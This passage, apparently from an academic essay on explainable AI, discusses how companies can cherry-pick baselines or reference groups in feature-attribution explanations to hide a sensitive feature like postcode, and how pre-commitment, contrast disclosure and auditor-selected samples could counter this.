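Fixing the question before anyone sees the scores is a rule of honest communication. The timing does not change whether the answer is true, but it affects how much we can infer from being told that answer. Suppose a sensitive feature ranks first under 80% of reasonable baselines. A company that commits to one baseline chosen at random has a 20% chance of getting a result that ranks another feature first. If it can try ten independent baselines and report whichever result it likes, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Real baselines are not fully independent, so the increase would usually be smaller.

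On the contrastive theory, "income contributed −10" is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison, just as Schaffer thinks a causal claim is incomplete without its contrasts. Disclosing the comparison to the recipient is also a matter of honesty, and Pliatsika's disclosure card would be one way to do it.

Disclosure wouldn't have been enough in Laberge and colleagues' scenario, because the company could accurately describe its references as 200 people from the relevant group. The auditor also needs to know how the company selected them or, preferably, to select them herself. She already has an output for every person in the dataset, so she could pick 200 people at random and request their records. The company could still falsify the records, but it couldn't choose which people to use as references.

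Committing to a contrast in advance doesn't always help either, because the bank can know without calculating any scores that comparing the borrower with her neighbours will give her postcode a 0. She could ask for a different comparison, but only if she suspected that her postcode mattered. The right to choose a contrast is therefore of little use to her unless the bank also tells her which features could each have changed the decision on their own, which in her case are her income and her postcode.
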